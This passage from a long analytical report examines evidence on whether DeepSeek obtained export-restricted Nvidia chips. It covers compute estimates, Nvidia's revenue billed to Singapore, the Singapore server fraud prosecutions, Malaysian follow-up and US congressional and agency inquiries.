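His argument about scale is the most persuasive, and it would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two or three. His comparison with American companies is weaker. Correcting "H100s" to "Hopper chips" halves the estimate of DeepSeek's computing power, though he wrote in the footnote making the correction that it made little difference. The xAI cluster he used for comparison had 100,000 H100s, about four times the 24,500 H100-equivalents in the table, and many of DeepSeek's H20s may not have arrived. If DeepSeek had only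 the chips reported in its papers, xAI's cluster had nearly twenty times as much computing power. In that case a shortage of chips probably did shape DeepSeek's work, as Liang had suggested when he complained about the chip bans.

### Replies and later estimates

Nvidia responded on 27 January, the day its shares fell 17% because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. The company said DeepSeek's work showed how developers could create new models with "widely-available models and compute that is fully export control compliant". It also predicted that demand for DeepSeek's services would require more Nvidia chips, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025). Nvidia gave the same statement to the website Wccftech when asked about Wang's claim. Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With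 US Export Restrictions* presented the statement as an endorsement of DeepSeek.

Nvidia did not say how many chips DeepSeek had, and it did not rule out that some were H100s. As the seller, it had reason to want investors to think that DeepSeek needed many chips, and Washington to think that all of them were obtained legally. DeepSeek did not settle the question by saying how many chips it had.

Researchers who examined the claim in February were wary of the 50,000 figure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cited Patel for "at least 20,000" Hopper chips, half of them H100s and half H800s. That count excludes the H20s, some of which SemiAnalysis had described as orders. *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from NSDPI at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases "unsubstantiated" and listed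 the number of H800s as unknown.

In June 2025 three unnamed people told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. A US official told Reuters that the company had access to "large volumes" of them (Taipei Times, 2025). Neither account included a number. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 would fit both descriptions, but a much smaller number, such as 3,000, might fit them too.

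Reuters could not verify how many H100s DeepSeek had, if any. Nvidia now gave a more specific denial, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*: "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." Nvidia did not describe the review. If the review relied on sales records, it could easily have missed chips that a middleman had bought for someone else.

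Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also argued that DeepSeek left the computing used for R1 out of its paper because the figure would have revealed a larger stock of GPUs. This argument looked weaker by September, after DeepSeek published a figure that was only about a twentieth of V3's GPU hours. That much computing does not require a large stock, although the company may have left something out again.

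Congress later obtained internal Nvidia documents. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) quoted one as stating that V3 had needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them. The letter does not give the number of chips DeepSeek owned.

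## Early 2025: the Nvidia revenue billed to Singapore

In late January 2025, some Americans began to suspect that DeepSeek had obtained H100s through Singapore, largely because of one line in Nvidia's accounts. Customers with a billing address in Singapore had supplied 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2024, up from 9% two years earlier. The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* presented the increase as suspicious and named Singapore as one of the main alleged sources of smuggled chips.

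John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, cited the Singapore revenue in a letter to the national security adviser on 29 January. Bloomberg's *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore* reported that they wanted "strict licensing requirements" for countries like Singapore unless those countries cracked down on shipments to China. It also reported that the FBI and the White House were looking into the matter.

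There were other grounds for suspicion, though unlike the revenue share they were not quantified. In 2023 the Biden administration had extended its chip restrictions to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on to China, including parts of Southeast Asia, but left out Singapore, as Bloomberg noted. The technology publication The Information had described smugglers who used shell companies and sham data centres. A source told Reuters of organised smuggling from Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Diplomat.

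### The Singapore share and the China rules

Nvidia billed $536 million to Singapore in the three months to October 2022, out of total revenue of $5.9 billion. In the same quarter two years later, it billed $7.7 billion there, out of $35.1 billion. The table gives figures for the periods between and after. Several rows come from subtracting one of Nvidia's cumulative totals from another.

| Period | Billed to Singapore | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Billed to China | Rules for China |
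|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to July 2022 | $1.4 billion | 10% | $3.7 billion | A100 on open sale |
| August to October 2022 | $0.5 billion | 9% | $1.1 billion | A100 and H100 restricted |
| November 2022 to January 2023 | $0.3 billion | 5% | $1.0 billion | Same |
| February to July 2023 | $1.8 billion | 9% | $4.3 billion | H800 on open sale |
| August to October 2023 | $2.7 billion | 15% | $4.0 billion | H800 restricted from 23 October |
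| November 2023 to January 2024 | $2.3 billion | 11% | $1.9 billion | H800 restricted |
| February to April 2024 | $4.0 billion | 16% | $2.5 billion | H20 on open sale |
| May to July 2024 | $5.6 billion | 19% | $3.7 billion | Same |
| August to October 2024 | $7.7 billion | 22% | $5.4 billion | Same |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | $6.3 billion | 16% | $5.5 billion | Same |
| February to April 2025 | $9.0 billion | 20% | $5.5 billion | H20 restricted from 9 April |
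| May to July 2025 | $10.2 billion | 22% | $2.8 billion | H20 restricted |

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue was already about 10% in the six months before the first restriction, when nobody had a reason to smuggle chips. It fell in the first full quarter after each of the two main rounds of tighter restrictions, in October 2022 and October 2023.

The 2023 ban is the better test, because it removed a chip that Chinese companies had been free to buy. Revenue billed to China fell from $4.0 billion to $1.9 billion in a single quarter. If Chinese customers had sent the same orders through Singapore, the Singapore figure should have jumped, but it fell by about $0.4 billion.

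That does not rule out smuggling through Singapore, since smugglers need time to set up companies and find suppliers, and Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue doubled over the next three quarters. Revenue billed to Singapore grew 14-fold between autumn 2022 and autumn 2024, while Nvidia's total grew sixfold. If the share had stayed at 9%, Nvidia would have billed about $3.2 billion there in the later quarter instead of $7.7 billion. The timing of this extra $4.5 billion or so a quarter fits a boom in data centre building by American cloud companies as well as it fits smuggling.

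### Invoices and deliveries

Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it sent the customer's bill. Suppose an American cloud company is building a data centre in Malaysia:

1. Managers in California decide to spend $100 million on Nvidia servers for the new site.
2. The company's Singapore office, which handles its purchasing for all of Asia, places the order.
3. Nvidia sends the invoice to the Singapore office and records $100 million of Singapore revenue.
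4. The servers travel from a factory in Taiwan straight to Malaysia.

If an American company's Singapore office is billed for servers delivered to Malaysia, the sale adds to Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue, even though nothing has passed through a Singapore port. The revenue would also count as Singapore's if the office ordered servers for a site in Texas.

Nvidia also has its own sales company in Singapore, NVIDIA Singapore Pte. Ltd. It transfers ownership of Nvidia's products directly to customers, according to the accounts of Nvidia's German subsidiary (Nvidia, 2024). The revenue table is based on where the customer is invoiced, not on the seller's address, so a sale by this company to a firm invoiced in Munich does not count towards Singapore.

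In its November 2024 quarterly report, before the questions about DeepSeek arose, Nvidia wrote that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". A year earlier, it had said only that it sorted revenue by billing location. When the accusations began, a spokesman told Bloomberg that Nvidia's filings give "'bill to' not 'ship to' locations", and that many customers use Singapore offices to buy products destined for the United States and other Western countries.

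### What Singapore's government said

The Singapore government first responded on 1 February, in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025). The ministry acknowledged the 22% share but relied almost entirely on Nvidia's account of it, and gave no findings of its own at this stage. It also repeated Nvidia's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore. The ministry said it expected American companies to obey US export controls and Singapore law, and that Singapore's customs and police would keep working with their American counterparts.

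On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of the company's overall revenue, as far as officials' checks so far indicated (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). He said large enterprises and the government were using most of these products in Singapore. He understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore had involved no shipments into the country.

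Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the 1% and the 22% both applied to the three months to October 2024. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament that 22% of Nvidia's sales were booked to entities with operations in Singapore and that "only 1% physically came to Singapore" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). Tan's figure was 1% of all Nvidia's revenue, or nearly 5% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore, though Balakrishnan's wording could be taken to mean 1% of the 22%.

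In Parliament, opposition MP Jamus Lim compared about $7 billion of Singapore revenue with Nvidia's nine-month total of $91 billion, according to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). The $7 billion covered only three of those months. Singapore revenue for the full nine months was $17.4 billion, or 19% of the total, so Lim's conclusion that Singapore accounted for around 20% was roughly right. Lim did not allege fraud and called the bookings legitimate accounting, but he thought such a lopsided figure was bound to provoke a reaction.

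### The figures in dollars

Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ran from late January 2024 to 26 January 2025, covers the whole period in which DeepSeek trained V3 and released R1. Nvidia said that goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of its revenue that year.

| | August to October 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue | $35.1 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Billed to Singapore | $7.7 billion (22%) | $23.7 billion (18%) |
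| Shipped to Singapore | Under $0.35 billion (less than 1%, according to Tan) | Under $2.6 billion (less than 2%, according to Nvidia) |
| Billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere | At least $7.3 billion | At least $21.1 billion |

The two figures are compatible because both are upper limits and they cover different periods. If Tan's 1% limit held for the whole year, Nvidia shipped less than $1.3 billion of goods to Singapore. By either figure, at least about 90% of the revenue billed there was for goods that Nvidia sent to other countries.

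### Who the Singapore customers were

A large share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, since ordinary purchasing by multinational companies produces the same result. Nvidia later published figures that allow a more direct check.

In August 2025 Nvidia reported that American-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders, by value, for export-controlled data centre computing products billed to Singapore in the previous six months. Unknown local traders could therefore have placed less than 1% of these orders by value. But those six months began after DeepSeek released R1, so the figure is not direct evidence about the chips used for V3 or R1. An American customer may also be a server maker that sells the finished machines to somebody else.

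Three months later the Singapore line disappeared. From its November 2025 report onwards, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters. It explained that billing addresses often reflected centralised invoicing, and that headquarters gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. It also recalculated earlier periods. The quarter that had produced the 22% now looked like this:

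| August to October 2024 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $14.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $5.4 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $5.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Singapore | $7.7 billion | Included in "other" |
| Other countries | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |

Companies based outside the United States, China and Taiwan bought only $1.1 billion of Nvidia's products in that quarter. Even if all of them were Singaporean, at least $6.6 billion of the $7.7 billion billed to Singapore came from the offices of American, Chinese or Taiwanese companies. This strongly supports Nvidia's and the ministry's statements that foreign firms used Singapore for their invoices.

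They had talked about American and European firms, but the new figures show that Nvidia also billed Chinese companies abroad. Counting revenue by customers' headquarters rather than by billing location raises Nvidia's revenue from China by $2.7 billion for the quarter, so Nvidia had billed Chinese companies at least that much outside China. The "other countries" line was too small to account for all of it, so at least $0.7 billion went through Singapore, unless Nvidia was invoicing Chinese companies in the United States or Taiwan. For fiscal 2025, the change raises revenue from China from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, according to Nvidia.

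None of that is evidence of smuggling either. Chinese companies could lawfully buy H20s, gaming cards and other unrestricted products that year, and a smuggler trying to hide a Chinese buyer would probably not let Nvidia record the customer as Chinese. The recalculation does show that Chinese demand for Nvidia's products was nearly 50% higher than the billing figures had indicated.

The newer method is also limited, because it covers only the companies that buy directly from Nvidia. In May 2026 Nvidia still warned that the end customer and the shipping location could be in a different country from the buyer's headquarters. Taiwanese companies, for example, build servers for clients worldwide. Nvidia estimated that 86% of its data centre revenue from them in one quarter was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

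### Diversion that these figures would miss

Tan's 1% figure also does not rule out diversion through Singapore companies, because the chips need not enter Singapore. A trading company registered there could order servers for a data centre in Malaysia, receive the invoice in Singapore, and then have the machines sent on from Malaysia to China. Nvidia would record a Singapore customer and a Malaysian delivery, just as it does for the cloud company in the example above.

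Diverted chips could also pass through Singapore without appearing in either figure. Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to server makers, so it may invoice a Taiwanese company and ship the chips to a factory in Taiwan. If that company then sells a finished server to a firm in Singapore, Nvidia records neither revenue nor a shipment for Singapore. Tan spoke of "products sold by Nvidia" and did not make clear whether officials had also counted other manufacturers' servers containing Nvidia chips.

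The sums involved are also small compared with Nvidia's sales. At about $27,000 a chip, the price implied by the SemiAnalysis estimate of DeepSeek's spending, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost $55 million, or 0.04% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. The 10,000 H100s in that estimate would cost $270 million, or 0.2%. A ceiling of 1% or 2% is several times the cost of either cluster. The 99% figure allows for less, but the remaining 1% could still amount to $190 million in six months, enough for about 7,000 chips.

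The same arithmetic weakens the original suspicion. The $23.7 billion billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025 would have bought more than 800,000 such chips, while the largest public claim about DeepSeek was that it had 50,000. Even if that claim was true and all the chips came through Singapore in one year, they would account for only about 6% of the revenue billed there.

To find diverted chips, investigators would have to follow particular servers from buyer to buyer, and Singapore's law gave its officials only a limited basis for doing so. Singapore controls strategic goods under rules agreed among many countries, but it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, and Tan classed the US chip rules as unilateral. Tan said the government would still investigate companies in Singapore that used deceptive or dishonest practices to evade controls they were subject to. A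 buyer's statements to a supplier about the final user could therefore matter more in a Singapore court than the type of chip. Before the end of February, prosecutors had brought fraud charges over such statements to server suppliers.

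## From February 2025: the Singapore server fraud case

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The next day prosecutors charged three of the nine with fraud over purchases of computer servers. The police were investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The press soon linked the case to DeepSeek, but no published charge or official statement alleges that any of the servers reached the company.

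### The charges

The alleged fraud was lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. Suppliers ask because US export rules depend partly on the end user. A supplier that believes its customer will run the servers in Singapore has little reason to refuse the sale, but it could break US law by selling the servers if it knew they were going to China.

Two of the three men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to tell suppliers falsely that an Aperia company would be the end user. The third, a Chinese citizen named Li Ming, controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023 he allegedly told the American server maker Super Micro that he was an employee of this company and that it would keep the servers and lease them to others, according to Singapore Police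 Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The first charge sheets mentioned only "the items" and did not identify them as servers with Nvidia chips, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025).

Prosecutors have since widened the case. They charged Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and four companies in July. The alleged lies to Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus now run from November 2023 to February 2025. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi is charged with money laundering because the police treat those servers as proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

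| Accused | Role | Charges by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Finance chief, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
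| Three Aperia companies | | 8 of fraud between them |
| Luxuriate Your Life | | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | | Charged over the 917 servers |

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. At a hearing in March 2025, prosecutors put the transactions at US$390 million and said they believed Wei had paid himself tens of millions of dollars in dividends. Wei's lawyer said he wanted to see proof of the amount, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Prosecutors later alleged that Wei had put about S$38 million (roughly US$29 million) of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house.

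US$390 million would buy about 14,000 GPUs at $27,000 each, the price implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. The 917 servers would hold about 7,300 GPUs if each had eight. Either number is comparable to the firm's estimate of 10,000 H100s at DeepSeek. But officials have not published the models or number of the chips in the servers, and a similar quantity is not evidence that they are the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

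### The route through Malaysia

K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said on 3 March 2025 that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. The open question was "whether Malaysia was a final destination, or from Malaysia it went to somewhere else", he said, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and called his information very preliminary.

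The table puts his account together with the later charges.

| Link in the chain | What officials allege or have established | What the people involved would have known |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to server makers | Prosecutors accuse neither side of wrongdoing | Nvidia knew which server maker was buying, but not necessarily who would get the servers |
| Server makers sell to Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | The buyers lied about the end user | On the prosecution's account, the server makers believed the buyers |
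| Aperia International sells 917 servers to Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Shi had reasonable grounds to believe they were proceeds of fraud | Both sides knew Aperia was reselling, but Shi may not have known what it had told its suppliers |
| Servers go from Singapore to Malaysia | Declarations about the final destination may have been false | Singapore's customs officers knew what the exporters declared |
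| Servers leave Malaysia | Police suspected this in 2025 and were still investigating it in late 2026 | Whoever arranged the shipment knew the next destination |
| Somebody uses the servers | No official has publicly identified the final user | The user may have known nothing about the statements made in Singapore |

Not every server necessarily passed through every link. It isn't clear, for example, whether the 917 servers were among those that went to Malaysia.

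At least some of Aperia's hardware seems to have ended up in China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Aperia Cloud Services, one of Nvidia's partners in Singapore, had bought Dell servers containing H800s. Chinese government filings later linked the servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng had obtained them. Longteng's founder, Alice Huang, had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that US authorities are investigating separately.

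This evidence points to a company other than DeepSeek, but it weakens a common defence of DeepSeek, which assumes that any H800 in China arrived lawfully before the October 2023 ban. If someone sent H800s there from Singapore after the ban, that assumption is not safe for any H800 in China, including DeepSeek's own, whose origin the company has not disclosed.

### How DeepSeek's name became attached

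The charges came four weeks after Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought chips through Singapore. According to The Edge Singapore, the broadcaster CNA (Channel NewsAsia) reported that the arrests were linked to shipments of Nvidia chips to China. Reuters then wrote that Singapore media had linked the case to a possible transfer of chips to DeepSeek. No official confirmed these reports, which may have been based on what investigators suspected at the time.

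Some later coverage stopped attributing the DeepSeek connection to local media. Yong's June 2025 story for Reuters kept the attribution. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore AI chip court case adjourned until August*, based on the Reuters story, described the three in its headline as "accused of illegally smuggling Nvidia chips to China for use by AI firm DeepSeek". Prosecutors had accused them of lying to server suppliers, but had not charged anyone with smuggling or alleged that the servers went to China.

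At the March 2025 press conference, a Bloomberg reporter asked Shanmugam whether any of the chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular. He neither confirmed nor denied it, saying the government would share such information at an appropriate time if it had it. He added that there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone on from Malaysia, "but I don't want to speculate".

He also called the case "unrelated" to the speculation about US export controls, though he went on to say that the servers might contain items subject to those controls. He seems to have meant that Singapore had opened the investigation itself. An anonymous informant had tipped off the police, and he said that neither the United States nor any other government had asked for the raids.

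The police statements on the charges in April and July 2026 do not mention DeepSeek either. Nor does the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a longer account of the wider investigation. The only public evidence linking the case to DeepSeek is therefore still unattributed press reports and the timing of the arrests. The timing is weak evidence, because a government under pressure from Washington over DeepSeek had good reason to act quickly on any tip about Nvidia servers, whoever the buyer was.

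### What Malaysia found and changed

Singapore had to rely on Malaysia to find out whether the servers had been sent on from there. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information, because "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export control law. They were examining whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit point and whether local companies acted as fronts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Nineteen months later, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said only that the case was very complex and that the police had reported their progress to the trade ministry. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says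 Saifuddin* (2026) reported that he declined to say whether the police had found evidence of diversion.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a trade ministry permit to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Importing them still requires no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry said that Malaysia, like Singapore, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

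Under the permit rule, Malaysian prosecutors can now charge exporters who ship the chips out without a permit, whatever the American rules are. But the rule came five months after the Singapore raids, so it can only apply to servers from this case that were still in Malaysia that July. It also depends on exporters declaring what they ship. Because chips can enter without a permit, officials may have no complete record of imports to check exports against. Teoh (2026) pointed out in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that data centres do not have to disclose their end users either.

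In November 2026 Singapore and Malaysia gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. Singapore's home affairs ministry wrote that it had sought information from the United States and from the countries the servers went to. The next day Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed's chips. Both statements could be true if Singapore's police had asked informally or about other companies.

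On 19 November a deputy trade minister told Malaysia's parliament that the authorities would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported, and whether the shipments were lawful (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Shanmugam had raised the question of onward shipments 20 months earlier.

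### Delays and pleas

The Singapore case has also moved slowly. In May 2025 prosecutors asked for a 12-week adjournment, and in June they asked for another eight weeks. Police needed the time to review new documents and wait for replies from abroad, and the investigation was not far enough along for a pre-trial conference, according to Malay Mail (2025).

Some of those replies were incomplete. The home affairs ministry complained in its November 2026 statement that Super Micro had given the police only "limited cooperation". Singapore had raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and repeated its request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September, with little result. This is awkward for the prosecution because Super Micro is one of the companies that the defendants allegedly deceived.

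Wei pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026, and Aperia denied wrongdoing. His lawyer called the charges "misconceived" (Gao, *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*). Woon, Lim and Li had not said how they would plead. Wei's lawyers said in a statement that the transactions involved suppliers and customers from the United States and elsewhere, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account (quoted in Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The lawyers may plan to argue that the rules on end users were unclear or changing. The court set pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies for 14 August. By mid-November 2026, it had not convicted or acquitted anyone.

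### What a conviction would prove

To convict Wei of fraud, prosecutors must show that he dishonestly took part in telling a supplier that Aperia would use the servers when it would not. They don't have to show which chips the servers contained, where they ended up or whether anyone broke American law. If Aperia had sold every server to a data centre in Malaysia that served only Malaysian banks, its statement to Dell would still have been false.

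A conviction would show that buyers in Singapore could get controlled servers by lying about the end user, provided the trial also established what the servers contained. The alleged lies began in November 2023 and continued while DeepSeek was developing V3 and R1, so the company could have obtained chips this way in time to use them, as could any other Chinese company with enough money.

The servers may also have stayed in Malaysia. Teoh reported an industry estimate that about half the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If DeepSeek had rented some of the servers there, it would have used chips bought by fraud without anyone moving them to China.

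The trial could still produce useful evidence, because Dell and Super Micro can identify individual servers by serial number, and sales or shipping records might show where some of them went. Investigators would then need to match a server to one that DeepSeek had owned or rented. An acquittal would not clear DeepSeek, because the court could find that Wei had not acted dishonestly without determining where the servers went.

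## 2025 to January 2026: the US government inquiries

At least three groups of officials in Washington were asking how DeepSeek got its chips while Singapore's police were tracing servers. Only the House committee on China published its evidence.

| Who was asking | First public sign | Question | Published by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and FBI | News report, 30 January 2025 | Did DeepSeek buy banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore? | No known findings |
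| Commerce Department | News report, 31 January 2025 | Has DeepSeek used chips that may not be shipped to China? | No known findings |
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Its own report, 16 April 2025 | How did Nvidia's chips come to power DeepSeek's models? | The report, and a letter quoting Nvidia's internal records |

### The reported probes of January 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to run the Commerce Department, criticised DeepSeek at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, a day before news of the first investigation came out. He said that Nvidia's chips, "which they bought tons of, and they found their ways around it", drove DeepSeek's model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). He also complained that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform, according to LatestLY.

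In those remarks Lutnick did not name a chip or explain how he knew. He may have meant smuggling, but his words would also fit the H800, which Nvidia designed to get around the 2022 limits and DeepSeek could buy lawfully for part of 2023. He was not yet in charge of the department's investigators, so he may have known only what he had read in the press.

The next day Bloomberg reported the White House and FBI inquiry, citing unnamed people. The FBI declined to comment and the White House did not immediately reply. Reuters then reported the Commerce Department's inquiry, citing one unnamed person, who said that organised smugglers had been moving AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Reuters story, which RTÉ carried as *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*, said Reuters could not determine whether DeepSeek had used any banned chips.

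Nvidia told both news agencies that it requires its partners to obey the law and would act on any information that they had broken it.

Observers speculated that DeepSeek had used restricted chips, partly because they thought it had probably trained R1 on a more powerful cluster than the one used for V3, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. investigates whether DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia AI GPUs via Singapore*. DeepSeek later reported in a September 2025 paper that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s, a quarter of the number it used for V3.

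Before the investigation had finished, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. They wrote that DeepSeek had needed the H800 "and possibly the more advanced H100", citing Bloomberg's story about the investigation. They were therefore treating an inquiry into whether DeepSeek had banned chips as a reason to think that it might. Their main complaint was that the Commerce Department had been slow to close a gap in its rules. The gap let Nvidia sell the H800, so if DeepSeek got its chips that way, it bought them legally.

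Within weeks, Commerce Department bureaus banned DeepSeek's software from staff devices to protect the department's information systems, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. The ban was separate from the question of how DeepSeek obtained its chips.

### What the House committee knew about the chips

The House committee's first complaint was also about the export rules. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter of 29 January (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025) describes DeepSeek as a heavy user of the H800 and the H20, both of which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. They cited DeepSeek's own V3 paper for the H800s and a blog post by the researcher Lennart Heim for the H20s. They asked the White House to consider restricting the H20 and to tighten controls on shipments through third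 countries, but they did not accuse DeepSeek of smuggling.

In its 16 April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote of "growing evidence of a coordinated effort" by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to import banned chips illegally.

The committee's report spends about two pages on chips and also covers data privacy, censorship and the copying of American models. The committee gathered its own evidence on copying by meeting American industry leaders and getting a written account from OpenAI of what DeepSeek's employees had done with its models, but it had no comparable evidence on chips. The table lists the report's main claims about chips and the sources its footnotes give for them.

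| Claim | Source the committee cited | How it bears on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia chips | SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | An outside estimate whose method is not public |
| DeepSeek and High-Flyer share 10,000 A100s | DeepSeek's 2024 paper and Chinese media | Confirmed by DeepSeek, which dates the cluster to before the ban |
| Nvidia quickly designed a chip that avoided the 2022 rules | *Wall Street Journal* | Describes a lawful product |
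| Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose as China's fell | Nvidia's filings, compiled by the committee | Shows where Nvidia sent invoices |
| Singapore charged three people over illegal exports to DeepSeek | Reuters and Tom's Hardware | The charges were for fraud and did not mention DeepSeek |
| Chinese buyers are getting Nvidia's newest chips despite the controls | *Wall Street Journal* | The quoted passage is about Chinese buyers in general |
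| The Commerce Department is investigating imports from Singapore | Fox Business | Goes back to the anonymous accounts of January |

The revenue chart is the only item the committee's staff compiled themselves, and they misread it. They described Singapore as the "destination" for a large part of Nvidia's sales, although the filings gave billing locations. They also linked Singapore's rise to the export controls, but by the committee's own figure, Singapore's share was below 5% in January 2022, so it had already doubled, to about 10%, before the first restriction that August.

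The committee's most serious error concerns the Singapore court case. It wrote that prosecutors had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in China". It cited a Reuters article whose headline describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips, but it seems to have followed its other source, a Tom's Hardware article whose headline describes a ring smuggling GPUs to DeepSeek.

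The committee's statement about the Commerce Department also differs from the original reporting. Bloomberg had reported that the White House and the FBI were asking about Singapore intermediaries, while Reuters had reported a more general inquiry at Commerce. Fox Business' *US reportedly investigating whether China's DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* summarised both stories and attributed the Singapore inquiry to Commerce. The committee repeated this as fact, omitting the word "reportedly".

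The report was more careful about the number of chips, writing that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted". The word "currently" matters because the US government had restricted the H20 only a week before the report came out. Of the 60,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate, 30,000 were of restricted types on 8 April. All 60,000 were on 16 April, although DeepSeek had acquired no more chips.

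The committee mentioned "state-linked hardware distributors" with ties to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, which could have been a lead on who supplied the chips, but it did not name them in the text or connect them with any purchase. It also did not consider whether DeepSeek had rented chips abroad, although it recommended controls on remote access to American chips. The export rules did not restrict such access at the time.

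### How the claims hardened

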